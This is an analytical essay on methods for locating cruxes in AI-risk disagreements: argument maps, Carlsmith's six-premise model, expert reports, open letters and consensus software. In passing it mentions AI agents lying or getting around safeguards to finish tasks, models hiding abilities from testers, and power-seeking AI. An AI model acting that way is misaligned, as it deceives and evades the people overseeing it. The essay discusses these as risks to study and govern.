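If one researcher puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% and another puts it at 33%, they can't tell from the two numbers why they disagree. They might disagree strongly about one premise or slightly about all of them. An argument map breaks a conclusion into the claims it depends on, so that two people can skip the claims they agree about and argue about the rest. In double crux, each pair has to find the relevant claims themselves, while a map is meant to set them out once for everyone to use.

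Some maps are drawings, and others are numerical models that calculate a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, observes that people who analyze catastrophic AI risks usually convey uncertainty by discussing several scenarios and rarely build an explicit probabilistic model. These analysts disagree about both the numbers and the structure of the scenarios. Disagreement about numbers is fairly easy to handle because users can enter their own, but disagreement about structure is harder because anyone who draws a map has to choose one structure.

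### From a diagram to a model

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) presents a diagram of important and controversial claims about alignment. Its boxes contain questions, and arrows lead from these to other questions, possible disasters and kinds of research. Some arrows are labelled with the answers "yes", "no" or "defer".

One box in the map covers whether the first artificial general intelligence will behave like a single agent pursuing goals. Someone who thinks it will has more reason to fear a superintelligence that resists correction, and to want something close to a proof that a system is safe, while someone who disagrees may expect a large collection of specialized AI services and can rely more on correcting mistakes as they appear. Cottier and Shah think this question is a strong crux between the two approaches. They also connect it to the belief,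 which they associate mostly with MIRI, that a catastrophic failure would be extremely hard to recognize in advance. A MIRI researcher and a critic arguing about safety tests could use the map to trace their dispute to the kind of AI each expects.

Cottier and Shah did not try to include every argument, and they warn that the map's arrows stand for loose connections, not logical implications. A reader noted that the map omits some nontechnical questions, such as whether AI researchers will be careful and competent by default. Herd later counted a similar question among the cruxes between MIRI and its critics. People who agree about every box on the map could therefore still disagree about the risk because they answer such questions differently.

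The map was also hard to maintain. Another reader asked why an arrow ran from goal-directed AI to humans losing out economically. One author was no longer sure, because a few months had passed and no one had written down the reason in detail. The author worked out a likely reason, and explained that a different arrow was missing because the connection was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget".

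In 2021 the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) began publishing a larger version of this map, which its members hoped to turn into a model that calculates probabilities. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), begins with analogies and general beliefs about AI. It then covers the ways people might build human-level AI, how fast such AI might improve, and whether training might produce a system with goals of its own. It ends with the effects of safety research and the ways people could lose control of AI.

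An arrow in MTAIR's model means that learning about one claim changes the probability of another, whether or not the first causes the second. The inputs include progress in computer hardware, competition between developers and estimates from experts, which users can replace with their own. The plan was for software to pick a random value for each uncertain input, follow the arrows to an outcome, repeat this many times and count how many runs ended in catastrophe.

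An invented example shows what the numbers add. Erin and Frank agree that a goal-directed AI would have a 40% chance of improving suddenly, and any other advanced AI a 10% chance. They also agree that the risk of catastrophe is 50% after a sudden improvement and 10% after a gradual one. But Erin thinks it 80% likely that advanced AI will be goal-directed, and Frank only 20%. Erin's chance of a sudden improvement is

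80% × 40% + 20% × 10% = 34%,

and her risk of catastrophe is

34% × 50% + 66% × 10% = 23.6%.

Frank's figures are 16% and 16.4%. Erin and Frank differ by 60 percentage points on whether AI will be goal-directed, but by only about seven on the risk of catastrophe. A drawing of the argument would have shown them the first disagreement, but not how little settling it would change their conclusions.

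Good inputs were hard to collect. Researchers disagreed about what some technical terms meant, so averaging their probabilities could have mixed answers to different questions. The team designed an exercise in which experts sort cards labelled with terms into groups and explain their choices, but had tried it only internally when it described it. The team also thought the map might be more valuable than any numbers.

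The 2022 summary report presented an initial version of the software that could take probability estimates. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes later work in the project, which added a second layer of uncertainty to represent how much experts disagree. Experts in most fields disagree much less. For example, two meteorologists seldom give a 15% and an 80% chance of rain for the same day. A later thesis tried to automate the building of such models. Its *Preface* credits the MTAIR team with showing that formal modeling of these arguments was possible, "even if arduously manual".

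### Carlsmith's six premises

MTAIR's software demonstration included a much simpler model by Joseph Carlsmith, according to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of the same thesis. Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, had published the model in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He divided the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true. Multiplying the six probabilities gave an estimated risk of about 5% that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

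Carlsmith invited reviewers to give their own probabilities so that readers could see where the reviewers disagreed with him. In the table, Hannah is an invented reviewer who uses his six premises but assigns most of them higher probabilities than he does.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Hannah | Hannah's figure divided by Carlsmith's | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build AI that plans strategically and has advanced abilities, at a feasible cost | 65% | 80% | 1.23 | 11% |
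| 2. They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 90% | 1.13 | 6% |
| 3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive systems that do | 40% | 80% | 2.00 | 37% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause enormous damage | 65% | 80% | 1.23 | 11% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 75% | 1.88 | 34% |
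| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 1.00 | 0% |
| All six | 5.1% | 32.8% | 6.39 | 100% |

The last column gives each factor's share of the logarithm of the total ratio. Hannah's total is 6.39 times Carlsmith's, and 6.39 is the product of the six factors above it. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so it can be divided into shares. For example, the natural logarithm of 2.00 is 0.69, which is 37% of 1.85, the natural logarithm of 6.39. The shares add up to 99% because of rounding.

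In percentage points, the effect of the third premise depends on who changes their mind. If Hannah adopted Carlsmith's 40% for that premise, her total would fall from 33% to 16%, by about 16 points. If Carlsmith adopted her 80%, his total would rise from 5% to 10%, by about 5 points. In both cases, the total changes by a factor of two.

The third and fifth premises together account for 71% of the gap. Hannah and Carlsmith could leave incentives aside and discuss how hard alignment is and whether people could contain a failure. They still would not know who is right, or whether any experiment could settle either question.

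The breakdown can also reveal a disagreement between people whose totals match. Ivan, another invented reviewer, gives the premises 90%, 90%, 10%, 80%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 4.9%. In a survey of p(doom), he and Carlsmith would appear to agree. But Ivan is fairly confident that alignment will not be especially hard, so he may see little point in research that Carlsmith thinks is important.

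In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The new total alone doesn't show what changed. He could have reached 10% by doubling the third premise to 80%, or by raising each of the first five by about 15% of its value, for example from 40% to 46%. Those two changes would call for very different discussions between him and his critics.

Numbers can also change as people copy them. The thesis chapter lists the probabilities in Carlsmith's model as 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%, which multiply to about 6.4%, but it gives the overall probability as 5%. Readers can catch this mismatch with a calculator, but they seldom have such a simple check for a misquoted prose argument.

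### FindingConsensus.AI

Most public figures never publish probabilities for a list of premises. In 2024 Nathan Young and his team launched FindingConsensus.AI, a website focused on SB 1047, a California bill about the safety of the most powerful AI models. The team estimated how public figures and organizations would answer specific questions, based on what they had already said, and displayed the estimates side by side.

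One question was how many companies the bill would cover in 2029, and the answers varied widely even though the question was fairly concrete. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, thought the number would almost certainly be above ten, partly because nobody knew how the state would calculate the cost of training a model. The argument about overregulation therefore depended partly on an accounting rule that legislators could have clarified. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so these forecasts can't be tested.

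Young rarely found a quotation that answered a question directly, so he thought it reasonable to estimate a position when someone's general view was clear. The venture capital firm a16z, for instance, had campaigned against the bill as harmful to the industry. He decided not to guess the views of organizations that had said nothing relevant, because readers would not expect an invented position. He had been tempted to, since people can otherwise avoid scrutiny by staying vague. The site labeled its answers as estimates, and people could ask Young to correct the ones attributed to them.

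Even with these precautions, it was unclear who had the right to summarize whom. People were wary of how many editorial decisions Young was making, and he found it hard to design a process that everyone considered fair. One reader wanted public figures to be able to opt out, and another asked whether they should also be able to opt out of articles about them.

Young hoped such a site could let a discussion resume from the last point everyone had acknowledged, like a checkpoint in a video game. He thought it was not yet clearly valuable. It did not attract thousands of visitors a day, but a journalist said this kind of site was useful, and several public figures were willing to post statements for it. Young mildly supported the bill, and the work had made it easier for him to empathize with some opponents. He also suggested adding software that looks for proposals both sides could accept.

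### Sorting arguments with language models

Koçak and colleagues mapped the views of public figures on a much larger scale in their study of the Lex Fridman podcast. In the earlier version, they sorted premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. In a revision dated September 2026, they separated forecasts from facts about the present, renamed moral premises "evaluative", and extended the collection to March 2026.

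Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarized each guest's statements about AI and extracted conclusions and premises from the summaries. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared their work and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk. The models then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about extinction. A pair counted as a disagreement only if one person could not hold both conclusions, and 82% met this test.

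For each disagreement, the models looked for premises that contradicted each other and checked whether resolving one conflict would remove another. They found seven conflicts between LeCun and Yampolskiy, four of which depended on whether AI will become more capable gradually. According to the models, five of the seven conflicts would disappear if the two men agreed about that forecast.

Facts about the present made up 39% of the premises in the debate about extinction, but only 19% of the underlying conflicts. More data about today's AI may therefore do little to reduce the disagreement unless it also changes what each side expects to happen later. The central difference was that optimists tended to see AI as something engineers design and can control, while pessimists tended to see it as something whose abilities and failures can emerge in ways that surprise its makers.

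The method might have found few conflicts about values only because it can't detect them. Two other debates on the podcast provide a partial check. In the debate about jobs, 48% of the underlying conflicts were about forecasts. In the debate about AI companions, about a third of all conflicts were about values, because guests disagreed about what counts as a good relationship. The models can evidently detect disputes about values when guests express them, but the debate about companions was small, and its higher share of value conflicts was not statistically significant.

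The study also provides a small test of whether worried people rely on longer arguments. Pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. The difference is statistically significant, but at less than half a premise, it is too small to support the view that pessimists rely on intricate theory while optimists rely on common sense.

Two doctoral students checked the arguments that the models had extracted from 30 summaries. In output from November 2025, at least one student had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments, and they also found arguments that the models had missed. After changes to the method, both students accepted 196 of 200 arguments from the same summaries without reservation. This check is encouraging but narrow, because language models had also written the summaries and the students did not assess the later step, in which the models classify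 the conflict between two guests.

Koçak and colleagues also acknowledge that their categories don't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good evidence. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, argued on the podcast that claims about extinction are speculation because nobody can test them. Rosenberg and colleagues found that disagreements about evidence were central to the dispute between their two groups, so a map without a category for them may miss an important crux.

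### When multiplication misleads

A common objection to models like Carlsmith's is that a long list of premises makes almost any conclusion look unlikely. People hesitate to give very high probabilities, and small understatements compound. If six premises should each get 95%, the conclusion should get about 74%, but someone who cautiously gives each premise 85% will arrive at about 38%.

People may also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when they estimate the probability of each later one. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of three premises has a 90% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each premise alone then has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three estimates gives 12.5%. But if the first premise is true, control is probably hard, which makes the other two more likely. The correct chance that all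 three are true is the average of 90% × 90% × 90% and 10% × 10% × 10%, which is 36.5%.

A third source of bias is that Carlsmith's list describes only one route to disaster, through AI that seeks power. It leaves out others, such as a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon.

Modelers can also overstate the risk by forgetting a necessary step, and a vivid story can seem more likely than its parts allow. Users can guard against both errors by estimating the total probability directly and comparing it with the product of the step probabilities. They can also list the steps needed for survival, as some concerned participants did in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. If the estimates conflict, the user's beliefs are inconsistent, but the user still has to decide which estimate to change.

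Researchers also disagree about whether breaking up a question improves the answer. In an exchange about a model of cyber risk, a commenter argued that experts would be more accurate if asked directly for the annual damage. Jakub Krys, who worked on the model, replied that narrower questions had worked better in his team's workshops with experts. He treated the reliability of combining the narrow answers as a separate question. Cyberattacks are common enough that somebody could eventually check such estimates against actual damage, but nobody can do this for existential catastrophe.

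### When people reject the breakdown

Some people will not accept the chosen premises at all. In the podcast study, Yampolskiy's argument formed a single chain of steps, while LeCun reached his conclusion by three parallel routes, any of which might be enough for him. A sequence of six premises suits an argument like Yampolskiy's much better than one like LeCun's. Narayanan and Kapoor object more fundamentally that nobody has grounds for assigning probabilities to AI catastrophe.

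The MTAIR team planned to include doubts about the structure in the model itself, along with doubts about long-range forecasting and about its choice of experts. Its demonstration combined Carlsmith's chain with an "outside view", an estimate from broader comparisons. With invented numbers, someone might give 70% weight to a model that puts the risk at 5% and 30% to one that puts it at 40%. The combined risk is

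70% × 5% + 30% × 40% = 15.5%.

More than three-quarters of this total comes from the model that the person trusts less. Two people could agree on all six of Carlsmith's premises and still get very different totals because they weight the models differently. They would have traced their disagreement to a general judgment about which kind of reasoning to trust, but that judgment is about as hard to test as the original question.

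### What a single probability hides

An estimate of 25% can come from someone with a lot of evidence on both sides or from someone who knows almost nothing. Andrew Lohn of CSET wants experts to separate these cases, and his *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) explains how with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The other three could have anything on them.

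You know that at least one of the six sides has a star, so your belief in a star is 1/6, or 17%. Belief here means the strength of the evidence in favor. At most four sides could have a star, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6, or 67%, which is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against. The gap between belief and plausibility represents your ignorance. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

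For AI risk, Lohn divides an expert's opinion into certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 100%. Belief is C, plausibility is 100% − N, and the implied probability is C / (C + N). He then shows that the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study could in principle have had equal belief in catastrophe, although their initial median forecasts differed by a factor of 250:

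| | C (belief) | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

In this case, the groups would agree about the strength of the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. The concerned group's forecast would also be very fragile. If new evidence moved one percentage point from ignorance to certainty of no catastrophe, that group's probability would fall from 25% to about 4%, while the skeptics' probability would barely change.

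Lohn doesn't claim that the participants thought this. He infers from their arguments that the concerned group probably had more belief in catastrophe and the skeptics had more evidence against it. The concerned group's forecasts also changed little over eight weeks, which makes such extreme ignorance unlikely. But the study didn't ask about ignorance, so nobody can calculate the actual figures.

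When a government combines expert opinions, it matters whether the experts' remaining uncertainty reflects ignorance or a belief that AI is safe. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% reflect ignorance, neither expert has evidence against catastrophe, and their combined belief in it is 32%. If those shares are instead belief in safety, one standard rule gives a combined belief in catastrophe of about 4% and another gives 3%. For experts who have read the same articles, as many AI safety researchers have, Lohn recommends a method that looks for a compromise instead of adding up their evidence.

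He admits that having several rules that give different and sometimes paradoxical results is an important shortcoming. Experts also have less practice with belief and plausibility than with probability, and all three are attempts to quantify something that may be unknowable. His most practical suggestion, which requires none of the formulas, is that policymakers who ask an expert how likely a catastrophe is should also ask how strong the evidence for it is and how strong the evidence against it is. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer both questions without giving a p(doom).

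## Expert reports, research agendas and open letters

Legislators can't question every expert about how strong the evidence on AI risk is. Governments, conferences and campaign groups try to help by asking many researchers to support one document. They usually get that support by leaving out the questions the researchers disagree about most.

### The International AI Safety Report

At the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, governments asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The second edition of that assessment, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. More than 30 people wrote it, led by the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the more widely quoted figure of over 100 experts also counts the advisers. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A full draft then went for review to nominees of more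 than 30 countries and international organizations, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers decided which comments to accept, and no government could overrule them.

These contributors disagree about many things. Kapoor was one of the writers, and Narayanan was a senior adviser alongside Hinton and Russell. Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, was an informal reviewer. But the most confident people on each side are missing, as they were from McLean's interviews. Neither LeCun nor Yudkowsky is among the writers, senior advisers or named reviewers, and MIRI is not among the civil society groups.

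A narrow scope made agreement on the International AI Safety Report 2026 easier. The report covers only "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable general-purpose systems, while the 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. The 2026 edition makes no policy recommendations, so people who want a treaty and people who want voluntary tests could both work on it.

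Readers learn little about who dissented. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any other contributor or any government. Bengio and colleagues write in the introduction that contributors differ on some points, but don't list the points there. They do present disputes in the wider field as findings. For example, they write that some economists expect new work to make up for lost work, while others think employment and wages could fall significantly. They don't estimate in the summary how many economists hold each view.

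### What one sentence about 2030 settles

Bengio and colleagues use this kind of wording in the summary's forecast, where they write that AI progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or "accelerate dramatically". Progress might slow because of a shortage of data or energy, or accelerate if AI speeds up AI research.

The report shows ministers that neither a plateau nor a runaway acceleration in AI progress is a fringe idea. It describes AI improving AI as a plausible route to much faster progress. Narayanan and Kapoor both worked on the report, although Alexander had been surprised at how little they had written about that possibility.

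The sentence leaves out how likely each outcome is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Julia gives a dramatic acceleration a 60% chance and Karl gives it 5%. Both can call it plausible and accept the sentence. Now suppose a government could spend $1 billion on preparations that would prevent $10 billion of damage if the acceleration came. Spending the money makes sense if the chance is above 10%, so Julia would advise the government to spend it and Karl would advise against it.

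Elsewhere in the report, Bengio and colleagues include capability forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which range from stagnation to acceleration. Scenarios help a minister picture the range of possible outcomes, but someone still has to judge which deserves the most money.

### Agreement on what to study

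In April 2025, researchers from universities, companies and governments met in Singapore to agree on research priorities rather than findings. The resulting Singapore Consensus groups the priorities into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release.

People can agree on a research agenda and start work on it without agreeing on how large the risk is, because they can want the same experiment for opposite reasons. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% may want a reliable test for deception to show that the worry is exaggerated, while someone who puts it at 50% may want the same test to catch a dangerous model. The research also has uses unrelated to catastrophe, such as helping a company that sells AI to hospitals learn when its systems will fail.

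A list of topics doesn't settle how to divide the money. Cotra and Hubinger could both endorse a list that includes outside tests and interpretability, then disagree about which should get most of the budget. Nor does it settle whether companies should keep building more capable systems while the research is under way. Tegmark, who helped plan the Singapore meeting, argued six months later that the field had split into two camps over that question.

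### The climate panel as a model

Bommasani (October 2025) argued in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that AI has no proper institution for forming a consensus. He separates three jobs: generating evidence, synthesizing it, and working out what experts generally agree it shows. He considers the International AI Safety Report the best available synthesis, and thinks it should remain a synthesis rather than also trying to form a consensus, because producing it already takes more than a hundred people many months.

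Bommasani wants NeurIPS to do the third job. The conference has a strong scientific reputation, and more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. He thinks the international AI summits are too political. At the 2023 summit, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, spoke of threats to humanity as a whole. At the 2025 summit, her successor, J.D. Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

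His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Governments and organizations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, disciplines and institutions. Three groups of authors cover the physical science, the effects of climate change, and ways to limit it. They meet repeatedly and argue until they agree, rather than voting. If they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical ranges. In recent reports, for instance, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. They may also set out rival interpretations and attach dissenting comments.

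Governments then go through the summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists can veto any change that misstates the science. Once governments have endorsed the summary, they are not supposed to debate its contents again in climate negotiations.

The International AI Safety Report differs from the IPCC on two of these points. Governments don't have to approve its sentences, which protects the writers from political pressure and helps them publish a new edition after about a year, where the IPCC takes five or more. But governments can more easily ignore sentences they haven't approved. The writers also don't have to attach a numerical range to "plausible". If they did, Julia and Karl would find out at once that they disagree.

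Bommasani proposes three inexpensive pilots for NeurIPS:

- a standing working group that would pursue consensus all year and present its conclusions at the conference;
- a one-year track for papers that survey scientists' views, reanalyze conflicting evidence or develop new methods for reaching agreement;
- a debate in the main program on a question without a consensus, with surveys of the community before and after the conference.

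Bommasani also suggests two topics: which tests of AI models are reliable enough for a law to require, and how a law should decide which models it covers. For the second, President Biden's executive order on AI used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training computation. Some researchers defend such thresholds, some consider them a poor guide to risk, and others would combine them with more direct measures of danger. Bommasani deliberately avoids broader questions such as whether governments should regulate AI now.

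The choice of topics is probably the best part of the proposal, because researchers can check whether a test gives the same result twice, or whether models above a threshold have more dangerous abilities than models below it. They can't check a prediction of catastrophe by 2100 in the same way. The debates look less promising, since eight weeks of discussion hardly changed the views of the Forecasting Research Institute's participants, but the surveys would at least show whether anyone had changed their mind. NeurIPS would need a much higher response rate than Field got, though, because the organizers couldn't claim to have found the field's consensus if nine in ten authors ignored the survey.

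Bommasani recognizes that AI companies fund much of NeurIPS and that their employees make up a large part of its audience. He thinks the conference can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in paper review. That seems optimistic, because one reviewer with an interest in a paper is easy to replace, while a law on AI testing would affect the employers of a large share of the field.

Bommasani also reports the criticism that the IPCC, by seeking consensus, may play down extreme possibilities, because scientists find it easiest to agree on the expected outcome. This matters more for AI than for climate because, as he notes, AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. An AI panel that followed the IPCC too closely might therefore agree on everything except extreme risks, which were the original concern.

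### Whether AI has enough evidence for a consensus

Climate scientists could measure carbon dioxide and temperature for decades and compare the results with physics that nobody seriously disputed. A writer who is very worried about AI concedes, in an essay for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, that research on AI risk will almost certainly never have evidence this strong.

The author still defends the slow standards of science. Just as a court excludes rumors that a sensible person might consider, science excludes plausible arguments until somebody has tested them. In return, it produces facts that people must accept whatever their priors. Science can't give people the shared prior that Aumann's theorem assumes, but it can find evidence with a likelihood ratio so large that the prior hardly matters. The author also fears that if governments relaxed these standards, they would be more likely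 to ban vaccines than to pass careful AI laws.

AI changes too fast for scientific consensus to form at the pace it did on climate change. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human emissions would warm the planet, but a scientific consensus took about 80 more years, and the first IPCC report came out in 1990. By the time a careful study of one generation of AI is ready, people may be using the next. METR ran a randomized trial in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow experienced programmers down. When researchers tried to study tools from late 2025 the same way, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on, because they didn't want to risk having to do their normal tasks without AI.

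The author still thinks a consensus is possible, because researchers can also settle questions sooner when progress is fast. They used to argue about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without supervision. Companies have now done all three, and thousands of public examples show agents lying or getting around safeguards to finish a task. Bommasani adds that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely before they reached a consensus.

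These examples support a modest version of the claim. They settled questions about how people use AI and how current systems behave, which may be enough to justify technical standards, the author's immediate aim. They don't show whether the same behavior in a much more capable system would end in disaster. Climate models also project from the present to the future, but they rely on equations that scientists have tested against a long record, and AI researchers have no such equations.

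Experts can sometimes agree on how to measure a risk before they agree on its size. Bommasani cites the discussion in the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report of whether developers should release models for anyone to download. The report found broad agreement that people should judge this by marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what is already possible without it. Experts still disagreed about how large the marginal risk was, but a disagreement about one defined quantity is easier to settle than one about whether openness is dangerous.

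### "Pacing the Frontier"

A short public statement, like those of 2023 and 2025, doesn't need a panel or years of review. But the 2025 statement depends on scientists agreeing later, because its proposed ban on superintelligence would last at least until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could build it safely, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. The statement therefore relies on a kind of institution that Bommasani says does not exist.

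On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter with a more cautious request. It asks the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. Signers only had to agree that the world should be able to slow down.

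The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and Willison later counted 1,324. The first day's list, as copied by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously. The named signers include Shah, Hubinger, Carlsmith (now at Anthropic) and Dean Ball (now at OpenAI). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also signed, although he had not signed the 2025 statement. According to Notebookcheck, two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organized the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic later backed it as companies.

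Seventy of the first 1,134 signers left public comments, and these show how much disagreement one sentence can hold:

| Question | One signer | Another signer |
|---|---|---|
| Is a slowdown already necessary? | Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks survival depends on coordinating one | Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic thinks the pace isn't yet dangerous |
| Could slowing down do harm? | Luke Bennett of Anthropic sees nothing to lose | Danny Sawyer of Google thinks a careless attempt could do more harm than good |
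| How much should governments do? | Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now | Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes the new tools will not be expansive |
| What about China? | Michael Thiessen of Google wants to work with it | Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its edge |
| What would slowing down mean? | Grace Atwood of Anthropic wants to move effort into safety without doing less research | Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks an indefinite ban may become urgent |

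The ten commenters chose to comment, so their comments don't show how common each view is. But if governments built the tools, these commenters would probably disagree about when to use them. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague, and one signer from Meta wrote that people would need much more clarity about what the ability to pace AI means. The vague wording helped the organizers collect signatures but postponed the hardest decisions.

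Some signers valued the letter for what other people would learn from it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that it helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner of Google expected coordination to become possible once everyone, in China as well as the United States, sees that the others want to slow down too. This is Aumann's idea of common knowledge, applied here to what people are willing to do.

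Whether common knowledge is enough depends on what the companies want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, where each company does better by racing whatever its rivals do, even though all would prefer a joint slowdown. If that is literally true, a letter can't solve the problem, because each company would still gain by racing after the others had stopped. Solving it would take inspections and penalties. But some companies may be willing to slow down as long as their rivals do. They mainly lack assurance that their rivals will, and more than a thousand signatures from rival companies provide a little. In both cases, companies need a way to check on each other, so the letter's request for tools makes sense.

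### Problems that AI safety and AI ethics share

The International AI Safety Report dropped bias and privacy, leaving out much of what AI ethics researchers study, such as discrimination by software that screens job applicants. AI ethics and AI safety researchers have long accused each other of drawing attention and money away from the real problem.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, March 2026) describes four ways of handling this tension. The two communities can try to discredit each other, refuse to engage, share conferences and panels while pursuing separate agendas, or openly map their disagreements and look for work to do together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the last approach "critical bridging". They concentrate on "bridging problems", which are research problems that both communities need to solve, and do not try to reconcile the communities'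 values.

To find such problems, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,550 papers published up to July 2025. Of these, 1,770 were ethics papers from that field's two main conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took 383 safety papers from an earlier review and gathered 1,397 more from research groups and individual authors. They used software to group the papers by the words in their titles and abstracts, developed categories from these groups, and then labelled the risks and remedies in the papers.

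The ethics papers focused more on injustice and harm that has already happened, while the safety papers focused more on preventing harm from future AI abilities. Papers in both fields raised concerns about transparency, results that other researchers can't reproduce, and weak governance.

The overlap may be somewhat smaller than the labels suggest. "Transparency" can mean telling a rejected applicant how a company used AI or working out what happens inside a neural network, and titles and abstracts don't always show which. The collection also leaves out blog posts on safety and ethics research from outside the two conferences.

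In a hypothetical dispute, a government institute can afford 100 audits of AI systems a year. Ethics researchers want it to look for discrimination in hiring software, while safety researchers want it to find out whether the most capable models hide their abilities from testers. Both groups need developers to open their systems to auditors, keep training records, and let a second team repeat the tests. They could campaign together for one law that requires all this, which would give them a better chance of getting it.

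Safety and ethics researchers would still have to divide the 100 audits. A safety researcher who thinks AI might kill everyone will want most of them, say 80, to look for that risk. An ethics researcher who considers the risk speculative will think those 80 are wasted while real applicants lose jobs. The shared law doesn't help them divide the audits, because the division depends on how likely and serious each group thinks the other's harms are. It might help later, if the first audits found much more of one problem than of the other.

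### RAND's common ground on strategy

The same month, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) looks for agreement in a dispute about national strategy. RAND, an American research organization that advises on defense and other policy, published the paper. Yuan (2026) introduces a Chinese version for a research center at Fudan University in Shanghai, and describes the debate as increasingly polarized between people who insist on rapid progress and people who see AI as an existential threat.

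Predd and colleagues argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI, whichever camp is right about the technology. People must be able to live alongside AI and keep meaningful control over their own future. Rival powers must also have security arrangements stable enough to give them the chance to build such a world. Each condition depends on the other. According to Yuan, the paper also finds that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding any future in which they can no longer decide their own fate.

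The disagreement between Moore and Thiessen over China is a fair test of this. Both could accept the two conditions and still disagree about what security requires. Moore could argue that it depends on an American lead, because a country that slows down alone is vulnerable to those that don't. Thiessen could respond that countries take more risks when they fear losing a race, so security depends on cooperation. Accepting the conditions wouldn't settle the disagreement, but it would turn a clash of loyalties into a question about what keeps rivals stable. Part of that question has a technical answer. If each country could verify that the other had slowed down, Moore's main objection would be much weaker, since he already accepts a slowdown that is international and enforceable.

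The framework would be less useful to someone who opposes ever building superintelligence. Its first condition assumes that people can live alongside very powerful AI and still control their future. Yudkowsky would say they can't with anything like current methods, so by agreeing to prepare for coexistence he would concede the point he most wants to dispute.

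## Software that looks for statements both sides accept

Predd and colleagues found their two conditions by analyzing a debate themselves. Software can instead search for common ground in the votes or written opinions of the people who disagree. Polis sorts short statements, Community Notes scores fact-checks on the social network X, and the Habermas Machine writes new statements. The developers of all three tools mostly had public and political disputes in mind, not arguments among specialists.

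### Polis

In a Polis conversation, participants write short statements about a question and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike, so nobody has to say which camp they belong to. It then shows which statements divide the groups and which every group supports.

Grouping matters most when one side is larger. In an invented example, 90 people in one group and 10 in another vote on two statements:

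| Statement | Large group: agree | Small group: agree | Everyone: agree | Product of the groups' shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should stop training larger models this year | 90% | 10% | 82% | 9% |
| Companies should report serious accidents to a regulator | 70% | 70% | 70% | 49% |

An ordinary poll would rank the first statement highest, but multiplying the shares of each group that agree puts the second far ahead, because a statement that either group rejects can't score well.

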